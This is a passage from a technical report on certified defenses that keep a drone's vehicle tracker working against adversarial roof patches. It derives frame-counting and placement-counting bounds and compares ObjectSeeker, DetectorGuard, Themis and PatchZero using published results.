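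A tilted view helps the defender by reducing the patch's share of the visible vehicle. At 60 degrees from straight down, a flat patch shows half its area, and the vehicle's side comes into view. If a branch hides part of the patch, the certificate remains valid because the attacker controls fewer pixels, all inside a region the proof already covers. But a branch over the front bumper hides clean pixels that the detector needed, so the certificate may fail.

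### Why frames are not separate cases

An attacker in models A, B and D sees the whole clip and chooses all the changes together. Suppose the certificate fails in 90 of the drone's 300 frames. The tracker deletes the track after 30 misses in a row, which the attacker cannot cause if no two of those 90 frames are adjacent. If all 90 are consecutive, hiding the vehicle in any 30 in a row is enough.

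Confirmation rules have the same weakness. If the detector repeatedly finds the vehicle in two frames and then misses it in the next three, every window of five frames contains exactly two detections. A tracker that requires three detections per window never confirms the vehicle, although the detector found it in 40% of the frames. An attacker with a screen could time the misses this way. A printed patch can't react to the video, but the misses it causes also tend to come in blocks. A track-level certificate therefore has to cover the worst arrangement of misses that the threat model permits, not just the average detection rate over frames.

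### What measurements show

Yuan and Zhang treat a fixed patch's effect as a region of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds, and a track is then a path that enters and leaves that region. To map the region they attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The victim was an image classifier, and the patch succeeded when the classifier returned the label the attacker wanted. These are the success rates for real photographs:

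| Distance | Angle below 15° | Angle 15° to 45° | Angle above 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| 3 m or more | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

The patch's effect varies unevenly with distance and angle. At a steep angle, the patch almost never works from under a meter away but works two times in three from a little further. If a camera passed the object at half a meter, the attack would stop working as the angle grew, but at two meters it might work throughout.

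Yuan and Zhang also tested detectors on computer renderings of real street scenes with traffic signs. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were vulnerable from different viewpoints, and the vulnerable region was lopsided because a car passes a sign on one side. Average attack success was 45.96% in the renderings and 45.26% in the photographs, but the renderings overstated success by about 15 to 17 percentage points at 3 meters and beyond. Drones view scenes from a distance, so renderings of this kind may be least reliable for the views a drone operator needs.

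Distance also affected attacks in other ground-level tests, but the pattern varied. Zheng and colleagues photographed a printed patch in 540 frames and found that the attack weakened with distance, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% at 0 meters to 85% at 9 meters. The attack was also weaker in brighter light. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 meters. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that performance was erratic as the view became more oblique, although the researchers had expected attacks to weaken steadily. Some patches still worked at extreme angles.

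The number of pixels across a patch is a better guide than its distance from the camera in meters, because distances do not carry over from a sheet of paper on a person's chest to a panel on a roof. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that a 2-meter decal designed with 256 color cells on each side, seen at 5.6 centimeters per pixel, has about seven cells per pixel along each side. The camera averages away the fine detail and records a patch about 36 pixels wide. At half the altitude, the patch would be 72 pixels wide. An attacker in model B can repaint the patch for each distance, but a single print has to work at all of them, which is one reason to expect real patches to fall short of the worst case.

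Results from aerial footage are mixed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on car roofs, in 7,351 frames recorded at 25 frames a second from heights of about 40 and 60 meters. They divide the detector's average objectness (its score for the presence of an object) with the patch by its average without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. In a side street, the ratios were 0.343 and 0.286 for moving cars, 0.251 and 0.285 for cars parked in the sun, and 0.255 and 0.197 for cars parked in the shade. In a car park, they were 0.208 in the shade and 0.509 and 0.746 in the sun. The caption of the results table cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the physical measurements may come from that study.

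Some of that effect may come from simply covering the roof. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered objectness by 29%, compared with 73% for the best optimized one, and they give no physical result for a plain sheet. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the effect of a control patch of the same size. In their simulations, the optimized decals then added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack success rate on any of four detectors, though they added 12 points on one model that labels every pixel. Their test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a true success rate of up to 13.3%, a range that includes the 12.1% they had simulated.

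Patches can also affect targets that do not carry them. In a real-world test in *PapMOT*, a patch worn by one of two pedestrians affected the other. For the drone, a list of regions that follows only the tracked vehicle would miss a patch on the car beside it.

Averages like Woo and Lee's leave out the order of the frames, which determines what happens to a track. A ratio of 0.25 could mean that objectness falls to a quarter of its normal value in every frame, so the detector may never find the car. It could also mean full objectness in every fourth frame and none in between, so the tracker would never come near 30 misses in a row. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a more informative measure, the longest unbroken time for which a detector misses a pedestrian in a video. The researchers filmed a person with a patch on an A4 sheet at distances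 from 20 meters down to 0, and report longer gaps than earlier patches achieved. An operator can compare such a gap directly with a tracker's deletion limit, but Woo and Lee don't report one for the cars filmed from the air.

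## Counting certified frames

A tracker loses its target after a long enough gap in detection, so a proof about a track must bound how many frames an attacker can spoil and how close together those frames can be. If the patch stays on the target, it appears in every frame used in the vote, so voting over frames can't provide this bound by itself. Certificates for the individual frames can provide it without a probabilistic argument.

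A literature search in October 2026 found no published certificate that counts frames in this way for a target under a patch attack. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow a target by camera, reports no known certified defense built for trackers of a single marked target. It explains that existing certified defenses mostly deal with misclassification, while a tracker has a different output and its attacker has a different aim. Most of what follows is therefore derived here and does not appear in any source. The exceptions are the condition for the majority vote and the inequality behind the count by placement, both of which have been published for a single input.

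### Certified frames add up

Let C be the set of frames in the clean clip for which ObjectSeeker's certificate holds. The threat model is the roaming patch, which may change its place and its content in every frame. ObjectSeeker then detects the vehicle in every frame of C, whatever the attacker does:

1. Pick any frame in C. Its certificate covers every image that the attacker can make from that frame, so it covers the one the attacker actually makes.
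2. ObjectSeeker processes each frame without using the others, so nothing the attacker does elsewhere in the clip can change the result for this frame.
3. Both steps apply to every frame in C, so all the detections occur together in the same attacked clip.

If C contains K frames, the attacker can't push the number of detections below K. This holds even if the attacker designs all 300 patches together and the frames are very similar. Independence matters only when predicting the number of successful frames from a success rate, whereas here the certificates guarantee detection in each frame of C.

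A K-of-N rule requires K detections within N consecutive frames. If frames 1, 2 and 4 have certificates, a tracker with a 3-of-5 rule confirms the vehicle by frame 4 at the latest, provided that it assigns those detections to the vehicle. That assignment needs a separate proof, since the guaranteed box may touch only a corner of the vehicle. Forty certified frames spread evenly over the clip would not guarantee confirmation, because no five consecutive frames would contain three of them. To prove that the tracker keeps a confirmed track, the operator needs the length of the longest run of frames without a certificate. If the tracker deletes a track after 30 misses in a row, that run can have at most 29 frames.

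C comes from clean footage, which the operator has only in tests. During a flight, she can instead use the live test, which runs the certification loop on the camera's own frame. If the tracker counts only the frames that pass toward its K-of-N rule, a patch within the threat model can't create a track where there is no vehicle. The rule then only has to filter out the detector's ordinary false alarms, as it was designed to do. But the tracker will confirm some real vehicles late or not at all.

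### What a majority vote proves

In a majority vote, each frame contributes one answer, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle", and the system returns the commonest. Let the true answer have a votes on the clean clip and its nearest rival b, and let the attacker control at most m frames. Each of those frames can take one vote from the true answer and give it to the rival. In the worst case the count is a − m against b + m, so the true answer still wins if

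a − b > 2m

Xiang and colleagues give this condition for voting defenses on a single image, where a small patch touches only a few of the voting pieces.

If the classifier labels all 300 frames "vehicle" on the clean clip, the majority vote survives any 149 corrupted frames, with a count of 151 to 149 in the worst case. If it labels 270 frames "vehicle" and 30 something else, the vote survives any 119 corrupted frames. But a roof patch that stays in view corrupts all 300 frames (m = 300), and the condition would then require a lead of more than 600 votes, which is impossible with only 300 frames.

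A K-of-N rule has the same limit. Suppose the detector finds a real target in n frames of a window and produces f false detections in a window without a target. After an attacker changes m frames, the rule still confirms the real target if n − m ≥ K and still rejects a phantom if f + m < K. Together, these conditions require n − f > 2m, which is the majority condition. With a perfect detector, a 3-of-5 rule tolerates two corrupted frames, whether the attacker is hiding a target or creating a phantom. Lowering K makes it harder to hide a target but easier to create a phantom, and no value of K works against a patch that corrupts all five frames.

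Voting becomes useful again when frames are certified. The patch is still in every frame, but it can't change the detector's answer in the certified ones. The attacker therefore controls at most the uncertified frames, and "vehicle" wins the vote whenever more than half of the frames (at least 151 of 300) are certified.

Counting the certified frames directly is better than putting the number of uncertified frames into the formula as m. Suppose that 160 frames have certificates and 140 do not, and that the detector misses the vehicle in 20 of those 140 even without an attack. The clean vote is 280 to 20, a lead of 260, which is less than 2 × 140, so the formula gives no guarantee. Yet the 160 certified votes outnumber the other 140. The formula counts the 20 missed frames twice, once as votes against the vehicle and once as votes that the attacker could still change.

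### Why averages can't be multiplied

Published certified recall is an average over separate photographs, and it is tempting to turn it into a figure for tracks with the binomial formula. At ObjectSeeker's 18.0% for a patch on the object, the chance that at least three of five independent frames have certificates is

10 × 0.18³ × 0.82² + 5 × 0.18⁴ × 0.82 + 0.18⁵ ≈ 4.4%

If the five frames always succeed or fail together, the answer is 18%, four times as much. Both values are consistent with the average, as are others. The table shows what the average implies for a 3-of-5 rule, for a patch on the object and for a patch far from it. All the figures except the recalls in the first column are calculated rather than measured.

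| Certified recall per frame | Frames independent | Frames succeed or fail together | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0% (patch on the object) | 4.4% | 18.0% | 0 to 30% |
| 58.9% (patch far away) | 66.3% | 58.9% | 31.5 to 98.2% |

Let q be the share of five-frame windows that contain at least three certified frames. If 18% of frames are certified, a window contains 5 × 0.18 = 0.9 certified frames on average. Windows with at least three certified frames contribute at least 3q to that average, so 3q can't exceed 0.9 and q can't exceed 30%. It reaches 30% when three windows in ten contain exactly three certified frames and the other seven contain none.

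For the lower end, a window that meets the rule contains at most five certified frames and a window that fails it contains at most two. The average therefore can't exceed 5q + 2(1 − q). At 18% this allows q = 0, for example when nine windows in ten contain a single certified frame and the tenth contains none. At 58.9% the average is 2.945, so q is at least (2.945 − 2) / 3 = 31.5%, and at most 2.945 / 3 = 98.2%. For any K-of-N rule and average certified recall p, the limits are

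max(0, (Np − K + 1) / (N − K + 1)) ≤ q ≤ min(1, Np / K)

If frames succeed or fail together, assuming they are independent understates the guarantee in the first row of the table and overstates it in the second, so the assumption isn't a safe simplification.

The error is larger for long gaps. If each frame independently had an 18% chance of being certified, the drone's 300-frame clip would have about a 12% chance of containing 30 uncertified frames in a row, the gap that lets an attacker delete the track. If a vehicle's frames are instead either all certified or all uncertified, 82% of vehicles have no certified frame, and the attacker can delete all of their tracks.

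The same problem affects estimates of an attacker's chances. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), a study of attacks on multi-object trackers, considers a tracker that runs at 30 frames a second and deletes a track after 60 misses. To remove a track by hiding the object, a patch has to succeed 60 times in a row. The study equates this with a success rate above 98.3% (59 out of 60), which no earlier attack had come close to. That rate applies only to those 60 frames. Over a 300-frame clip, a patch that succeeds in 20% of the frames removes the track if those 60 frames are consecutive.

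### How alike neighboring frames are

Consecutive video frames of a vehicle shouldn't be treated as independent. A vehicle 160 pixels long that moves 4 pixels per frame shifts by 2.5% of its length between frames, and the light and viewing angle barely change. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) uses this similarity to defend self-driving cars, since a detector should find the same objects in similar places in frames close in time. For the same reason, a detector that can't recognize the vehicle from its last 43 columns in one frame probably can't in the next.

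The masks also cause variation between frames, because ObjectSeeker's lines stay fixed in the drone's picture, 21 pixels apart, while the vehicle moves across them. With a 64-pixel patch in the middle of the roof, a mask can leave either end of the vehicle visible, and the longer of these ends varies between 38 and 48 columns, depending on where the vehicle lies between the lines.

Assume the detector recognizes the vehicle whenever at least 40 of its columns are visible. Then 3 of the 21 possible alignments fail. At 4 pixels per frame, the failures are at least five frames apart. Every window of five frames therefore contains at least four certified frames, and the 3-of-5 rule always holds. If the detector needs 50 columns instead, every alignment fails and no frame in the clip is certified.

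Real detectors don't have such a sharp cut-off, but the example makes long stretches of success or failure more plausible than independent results from frame to frame. Forecasting track-level performance requires running the certification loop on video and reporting, for each vehicle, the share of windows that meet the K-of-N rule and the longest uncertified run. The published recalls include neither number because they come from collections of still photographs.

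### One placement for the whole clip

A patch fixed to the roof can't move to the worst place in every frame, so a proof that uses this fact can certify more than counting certified frames can.

A moving shadow can change which patch placement defeats the certificate from one frame to the next. In frame 1, shadow covers the front of the vehicle, so the detector has to recognize the vehicle from its rear, and a patch near the rear defeats the certificate. In frame 2, the shadow has moved to the rear, and a patch near the front defeats the certificate.

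| Patch placement | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frames that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | holds | fails | 1 |
| Near the rear | fails | holds | 1 |
| Either, chosen anew in each frame | fails | fails | 0 |

A frame is certified only if ObjectSeeker is guaranteed to detect the vehicle for every patch placement. Neither frame meets this condition, so the count of certified frames is zero. But the attacker must choose one placement before the clip begins, and for any choice, ObjectSeeker is guaranteed to detect the vehicle in one of the two frames.

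In general, let h(t, p) be 1 if frame t holds for placement p and 0 if it does not. Counting certified frames gives the sum over t of the smallest h(t, p). Counting by placement adds up h(t, p) over the frames for each placement separately and takes the smallest total:

min over p of Σ h(t, p) ≥ Σ of min over p of h(t, p)

The inequality holds because, for any fixed placement, each term on the left is at least as large as the smallest value for that frame. So the count by placement never certifies less. A K-of-N rule allows the frames that hold to differ from one placement to the next. The operator needs to find, for every placement, a window of N frames in which at least K hold.

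### Where the idea comes from

Researchers have developed this exchange of "smallest" and "sum" for models that give many answers about one input. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) explains that certifying each answer separately is overly pessimistic because it implicitly lets the attacker use a different altered input against each one. The paper studies models that label the nodes of a network, where a change affects only the answers for nearby nodes. On Citeseer, a standard test network, its joint certificate raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. A roof patch is a much less favorable case because it is close to the vehicle in every frame.

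*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) gives the inequality in general form, along with a case in which it does not improve the count. If each answer is safe against every change up to some size, a single change of the largest permitted size defeats all the vulnerable answers at once, so the joint count equals the separate one.

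A similar case would arise on the roof if the detector needed the same number of visible columns at either end of the vehicle. The middle of the roof would then be the weakest placement in every frame, because a patch anywhere else leaves more columns visible at one end, and counting by placement would give the same number as counting certified frames. Counting by placement gives a higher number only if the weakest placement changes during the clip, for instance because shadows, branches or the viewing angle change which part of the vehicle the detector can use. That will seldom happen over five frames, but it is quite likely over ten seconds.

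The closest published relative for patches is *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which protects a classifier that lists all the kinds of object in a picture. For each kind of object that it can't certify outright, its "location-aware" certificate records every patch position that could break the answer. It then counts how many answers break at each position and takes the largest count as the most answers an attacker can break. In the paper's example, a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and people. Each may be vulnerable somewhere, but a patch in the corner that threatens the dog and the bicycle can't also be near the top, where it would threaten the people. So at least one of the three answers is safe.

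On COCO, with one patch of about 2% of the image, this raised certified average precision from 41.8 to 44.9. The gain was largest in the middle of the recall range, where certified precision rose from 51.0% to 56.0% at 50% certified recall. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm becomes the count by placement if frames replace object classes. The gain might be a different size for frames, because a dog and a bicycle are in different parts of the picture and have different weak spots, while 300 frames of one vehicle have much more in common.

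### What counting by placement requires

In a single image, a patch position refers to the same pixels for every prediction, but a spot on a vehicle's roof can occupy different pixels in each frame of a clip. The proof therefore needs a map from the vehicle's surface to the image that accounts for the vehicle's position, size and direction. This map will never be exact, so the proof also needs an upper limit on its error that holds for the worst frame, not just the average one.

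The error enlarges the region that the masks must cover. If the map can be wrong by 5 pixels in any direction, the proof must treat a 64-pixel patch as a 74-pixel square. In the drone's picture, the longer visible end of the vehicle, which was at least 38 columns, can then be as short as 28. An accurate map therefore matters as much as a good detector, and a large enough error would cancel the advantage over counting certified frames.

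On test footage, an annotator can mark the corners of the roof in each frame. In flight, the map could come from the tracker's own box, but the attacker may be able to shift that box with the patch, so the proof would depend on the box it is supposed to protect. The patch can't affect the drone's motion sensors, but they measure the camera's motion, not the vehicle's. Landmarks on the vehicle in masked images could help, but only if the defender knew which masks had removed the patch.

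The assumption about the attacker is also narrower. It covers a print or screen fixed to the roof, but not a cloth that slides, a second patch, or a patch on a neighboring car. Xiang and colleagues suggest using physical limits such as printability and lighting to improve ObjectSeeker's certification, but the fixed position is more useful for a masking proof.

Limiting the patch to the vehicle does not help if the attacker may move it from frame to frame. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for a patch anywhere in the image as for a patch on the object, because the positions on the object were the hardest to certify. The improvement comes only from requiring the same placement in every frame.

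Counting by placement adds little computation. ObjectSeeker already checks patch positions one by one and stops when one fails. To count by placement, it has to continue and record the result for every position. At the drone's usual distance, the patch has 1,649 positions wholly on the vehicle, so a 300-frame clip needs 494,700 entries, all from masked images that ObjectSeeker has already processed.

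### The drone's ten seconds

To compare the methods, assume that the drone's vehicle drives in the open for 100 frames, passes a row of trees for 120 and is in the open again for the last 80. Beside the trees, shadow alternates between the front and rear of the vehicle every 20 frames, starting with the front. While one end is in shadow, the certificate fails only for a patch near the other end. In the open, it holds for every placement. Every conclusion in the table follows from this invented clip.

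| Method | Frames with a guaranteed detection | Longest possible gap | Consequence for the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote alone, patch in all 300 frames | 0 | 300 | No guarantee |
| Counting certified frames | 180 | 120 | Confirmed by frame 3, but the attacker may delete it beside the trees |
| Counting by placement | 240 | 20 | Confirmed by frame 3 and never deleted |

The 180 certified frames are also enough to win a majority vote, which proves that a vehicle was present but doesn't prevent the deletion. Counting by placement adds only 60 frames to the guarantee, but more importantly, it breaks up the long gap, since neither a front patch nor a rear patch can cause more than 20 misses in a row. As before, all of this assumes that the tracker matches each guaranteed box to the right track.

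### Certifying every tenth frame

The counting argument also applies when ObjectSeeker processes only some frames to save time. The proof then counts every frame without masks as a miss.

Applying the masks only to every tenth frame (1, 11, 21 and so on up to 291) reduces the detector runs from 36,300 to 3,900. The 3-of-5 rule then becomes unprovable, because any five consecutive frames contain at most one masked frame. One remedy is to apply the masks to each of the first five frames, and to every tenth frame once the tracker has confirmed the track. That takes 4,380 runs, about 12% of the original number.

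Keeping the track is easier. If the certificates for frames 1 and 31 hold and those for frames 11 and 21 fail, the attacker can cause at most 29 misses, from frame 2 to frame 30. A third failure in a row would raise this to 39 and allow the deletion. With masks on every s-th frame and deletion after R misses, the track survives j consecutive failed certificates if

s(j + 1) − 1 < R

At R = 30, the operator could therefore apply the masks to every thirtieth frame if she were sure that no certificate would fail, or to every fifteenth if she allowed one failure at a time.

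Beside the trees, every frame-wise certificate fails from frame 101 to frame 220. With masks on every tenth frame, the gap could therefore last 129 frames, from frame 92 to frame 220. For any one patch placement, however, at most two masked frames in a row fail, so the gap is at most 29 frames. Counting by placement still proves that the tracker keeps the track, but the proof would fail if the gap were one frame longer.

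At 10 milliseconds a run, 4,380 runs take about 44 seconds on one processor, so five processors could keep up with the ten-second clip. Each masked frame still needs 121 runs, so its result arrives about a quarter of a second late on five processors. Speed also matters for robustness. *FlyTrap* reports that target-following drones are more likely to lose their target when their models run slowly.

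The nine frames between masked ones are a weakness. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, an attack that hijacks an object's track instead of hiding the object had to fool the detector in only two to three consecutive frames on average across 20 video clips. It succeeded every time with as few as three frames. Guaranteeing a detection in every tenth frame limits how long the vehicle can go unseen, but leaves time for about three such hijacks between masked frames.

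Spreading the masks over the frames would avoid both the delay and the completely unprotected frames. Lyu and colleagues mention that a system could run the same mask pattern over several successive frames instead of repeating it on one, but their theorems do not cover video. ObjectSeeker could similarly run 12 of its 120 masks on each frame, so that every mask runs once in ten frames. With the unmasked run, that makes 13 runs per frame, which five processors could finish in 30 milliseconds.

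Almost no frame could then be certified on its own, because 12 masks can't remove a patch from every position. Counting certified frames would fail, but counting by placement might still succeed, since each placement needs a suitable mask only occasionally. The difficulty is that the vehicle travels 36 pixels in nine frames, nearly two line spacings, so a mask that removes a given patch and leaves enough of the vehicle in view in frame 1 may no longer do so by the time it is applied in frame 10. The loop would have to check the schedule of masks against every placement, and a schedule that works for a vehicle moving at 4 pixels a frame could fail for one moving at 7.

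## Alarms raised over many frames

ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per frame to guarantee a box on the vehicle. An attack-alarm certificate guarantees only that either the detector still finds the vehicle or the system raises an alarm. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gave the first certificate of this kind for object detectors, and its method takes about twice as long to run as the detector it protects.

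### How DetectorGuard raises an alarm

DetectorGuard compares an ordinary detector, which is accurate but easy to attack, with a second network that is less accurate but much harder to manipulate. For a picture of 416 by 416 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Run the ordinary detector and keep its boxes.
2. Run the second network, which sees the picture only through small tiles, 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. It produces a grid of 48 by 48 points, each with a score for every class. Set all negative scores to zero.
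3. Slide a window of 8 by 8 points over the grid, classify each window from the scores inside it, and add the result to every point in the window. Mark a point as "object" if its best score for any real class exceeds a threshold.
4. Erase all marks that lie inside a box from step 1.
5. If a dense cluster of marks remains, raise an alarm and return no boxes. Otherwise return the ordinary detector's boxes.

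If the second network misses an object that the ordinary detector finds, nothing happens, because step 4 only erases marks. The second network can therefore be quite poor without hurting normal performance.

The proof depends on the tiles being small. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 8 tiles in each direction, so it can alter only 64 of the 2,304 grid points, and at worst it lowers their scores to zero. To certify an object on a clean image, Xiang and Mittal first check that DetectorGuard finds it. Then, for every possible patch position, they set the affected scores to zero and check that a dense cluster of marks remains inside the object's box. If it always does, the attacker can avoid an alarm only when one of the ordinary detector's boxes covers some of that cluster, and such a box lies on the object.

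As with ObjectSeeker, that box may cover the whole frame. It may also have the wrong label, because step 4 uses only its coordinates.

The tiles also widen the area the patch affects. If the drone's 640-pixel frame is shrunk to 416 pixels, the vehicle measures 104 by 52 pixels and the patch about 42 by 42. Roughly 190 grid points have tiles that touch the vehicle, and the patch affects about 100 of them, so the cluster has to form from the remaining 90 or so.

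### A weaker promise, kept less often

The weaker guarantee has so far held for fewer objects than the stronger one. Xiang and colleagues tested both defenses, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, with the YOLOR detector and a patch covering 1% of the image. For a fair comparison, the ObjectSeeker figures here exclude its class-label guarantee, which DetectorGuard lacks. All figures are percentages.

| Test set and defense | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, on the object | Clean images with a false alarm |
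|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | none |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 | none |

Xiang and colleagues blame the second network, since provably robust classifiers still make many mistakes. On KITTI's road scenes, Xiang and Mittal certified only 2.1% of objects against a patch on the object, even though the patch covered 0.6% of the image.

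DetectorGuard's advantage is speed. On VOC, the ordinary detector took 54.0 milliseconds per image, the second network 48.5 and the comparison 0.2. Two GPUs can run the networks in parallel, so the defense adds almost no delay. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when total computation was limited to less than about 20 times that of the bare detector. If the second network again took about as long as the detector, DetectorGuard would need about 20 milliseconds per frame on one processor with the drone's 10-millisecond detector, within the 33-millisecond limit.

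### Sixteen false alarms in ten seconds

At a false-alarm rate of 5.2% per image, the drone's 300 frames would produce 15.6 false alarms on average, and an hour of flight about 5,600. The COCO rate of 2.4% gives about 7 per clip. The 1.7% that Xiang and Mittal measured on KITTI with another detector, YOLOv4, gives about 5. These averages hold even if frames are not independent, but they assume that the drone's video resembles the test photographs.

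False alarms tend to cluster in time. Most occur because the second network mistakes background for an object. If it classifies a rock as a vehicle in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next, so one clip may contain a hundred false alarms and the next none.

The obvious remedy is to warn the operator only after several alarms, but this changes what the certificates prove. Neither paper treats the case, though the count follows directly from the per-frame guarantee. A certified frame yields a detection or an alarm, and the attacker may be able to choose which. Suppose the tracker needs 3 detections to confirm a track and the system needs 3 alarms to warn the operator. With four certified frames, the attacker can allow two detections and two alarms, so the operator gets neither a track nor a warning. A fifth certified frame has to bring one of the two counts to 3. In general, forcing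 K detections or J alarms takes

K + J − 1

certified frames within the window. The table applies this to the 3-of-5 rule, with DetectorGuard's 5.2% false-alarm rate. The last three columns give the chance of a false warning in a given five-frame window when there is no attack.

| Alarms needed for a warning | Certified frames needed, out of 5 | Frames independent | Frames alarm together | Highest possible |
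|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 23.4% | 5.2% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.13% | 5.2% | 8.7% |

Requiring three alarms greatly reduces false alarms if they are independent but does not reduce them if they come in blocks. It also makes the guarantee fail if even one frame in the window is uncertified.

Keeping a track is easier than confirming one, because the tracker deletes a track only after 30 frames in a row without a box. Every certified frame among those 30 must have raised an alarm. If every run of 30 frames contains at least 10 certified ones, the attacker can't get the track deleted without causing at least 10 alarms within a second. If frames were independent, the chance of 10 false alarms in 30 frames would be about 1.7 in a million. A rock in view for a second could still cause that many, since its frames aren't independent.

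Filtering alarms by location is better than requiring a higher count. DetectorGuard raises one alarm for the whole picture, but its proof concerns a cluster inside the object's own box. The system could therefore ignore clusters outside the area where the tracker expects the vehicle, such as one caused by a rock on the far side of the road. The guarantee would still hold as long as that area contained the whole vehicle. Xiang and Mittal do not report where in the picture false alarms occur, so the size of the gain is unknown.

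Xiang and Mittal point out that defending only some frames of a video would also reduce false alarms. Defending one frame in ten would cut the average from 16 per clip to fewer than 2, but the other frames could not count toward K + J − 1.

### What an alarm is good for

Xiang and Mittal have self-driving cars in mind, where an alarm can return control to the driver. The drone's operator can look at the video and mark the vehicle by hand, or fly the drone to an angle from which the patch may fail. An alarm is also useful intelligence, because few owners have an innocent reason to put an adversarial patch on a vehicle's roof.

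A more automatic response would be to run ObjectSeeker's masks only on frames that raise an alarm. With no attack and a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, this averages about 8 runs per frame, which three processors could handle at 10 milliseconds a run. A frame with both certificates then has a guaranteed box, because either DetectorGuard returns one or its alarm starts the masks. A frame with only ObjectSeeker's certificate loses its guarantee, because the attack might not raise an alarm. On VOC, this lowers certified recall for a patch on the object from 21.5% to at most 12.0%. If the attacker causes an alarm in every frame, this approach saves no computation.

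An attacker may well want to trigger alarms. DetectorGuard's proof limits how far a patch can lower the second network's scores, but not how far it can raise them. A 32-pixel patch affects 64 grid points, and as few as 24 can form a cluster. A patch on bare ground could therefore set off alarms in frame after frame, provided that the ordinary detector draws no box there. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because an alarm satisfies it.

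This is a serious problem if the system follows step 5 literally. An alarm removes every box in the frame, including those on other vehicles, so 30 alarms in a row make the tracker delete all its tracks. The safer design passes on the ordinary detector's boxes together with the alarm. The guarantee still holds, and a roadside decoy no longer makes the tracker delete its tracks. Decoys still distract the operator, though, and a few dozen could teach her to ignore alarms.

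### Finding the patch and blanking it out

Other defenses avoid both the alarms and the 120 masked runs by locating the patch and covering only that area. None of them comes with a proof, because the attacker controls the pixels the defense uses to locate the patch.

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a system that searches for the patch in every tenth frame, called a key frame. Patches tend to produce a dense spot of very strong values in the output of the detector's first layer, whereas ordinary objects produce scattered ones. Themis covers the dense spots one at a time and compares the predictions. If only one of them changes the prediction when covered, Themis treats that spot as the patch. For the next nine frames, it estimates how the pixels have moved (optical flow) and shifts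 the mask over the patch accordingly.

Han and colleagues tested Themis on videos of people wearing T-shirts printed with an adversarial pattern. The YOLOv2 detector found 4.4% of these people without the defense and more than 93.8% with it. Searching for the patch in every frame improved this by less than 5 percentage points and made detection 3.3 times slower than with no defense. The version with key frames added only about 15% to 25% to detection time.

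In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) train a network to identify the pixels that belong to a patch, then replace the pixels it marks with an average color. The detector or classifier that processes the result needs no changes. They train the network first on patches optimized against only the detector or classifier, then on patches optimized against both that model and the network.

The table gives the main results in percent. The first row uses photographs from ImageNet. The VOC detection rows give average precision, and the others give the share of correct answers or detections. PatchZero's two video rows use UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions, and differ in how much of the frame the patch covers.

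| Defense and test | Attack, no defense | Attack, defense | Attacker knew the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, photographs | 14.0 | 85.8 | 82.0 |
| Themis, T-shirt videos | 4.4 | above 93.8 | not tried |
| PatchZero, detection on VOC | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 |
| PatchZero, aerial and satellite pictures | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| PatchZero, videos, 5% patch | 18.8 | no figure | 73.3 |
| PatchZero, videos, 10% patch | 0.0 | no figure | 76.2 |

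PatchZero has the better evidence, because Xu and colleagues let attackers who knew the defense optimize against it in video as well. It also did far better than H.264 video compression, which left 12.9% and 1.0% accuracy in the same two video tests. But the video evaluation used only 202 clips, the attack had 20 optimization steps compared with 100 for the image attacks, and the patch stayed in one place in the frame throughout each clip. The task was to name an action, so it did not require finding or following an object.

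Han and colleagues tested informed attackers only on still photographs. Their attacker penalized strong first-layer values to keep the patch from standing out. As the penalty grew, Themis recovered fewer objects, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 7.9%. They conclude that a patch can't be both effective and inconspicuous. That is encouraging, but they tested only one way of hiding a patch, and their attacker did not try to mislead the optical flow.

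### Where the proofs are missing

A proof for Themis would first have to show that its search lists the true patch among the candidates, whatever the patch looks like. The search counts a value as strong if it exceeds 75% of the largest value in the frame, so a patch that contains the largest value helps set the threshold used to judge it. An attacker might use a few extreme spots to raise the threshold above the values in the rest of the patch, so that the area no longer looks dense with strong values. Nobody seems to have tested this.

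The optical flow would need a proven limit on its error. Han and colleagues report that errors in the flow lower mean average precision by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop is small because covering most of a patch is usually enough to disable it. A proof can't rely on that, because the attacker still controls any strip left uncovered. Flow estimates also assume that a surface keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. A shadow can break that assumption, and an attacker can break it deliberately with a screen on the roof.

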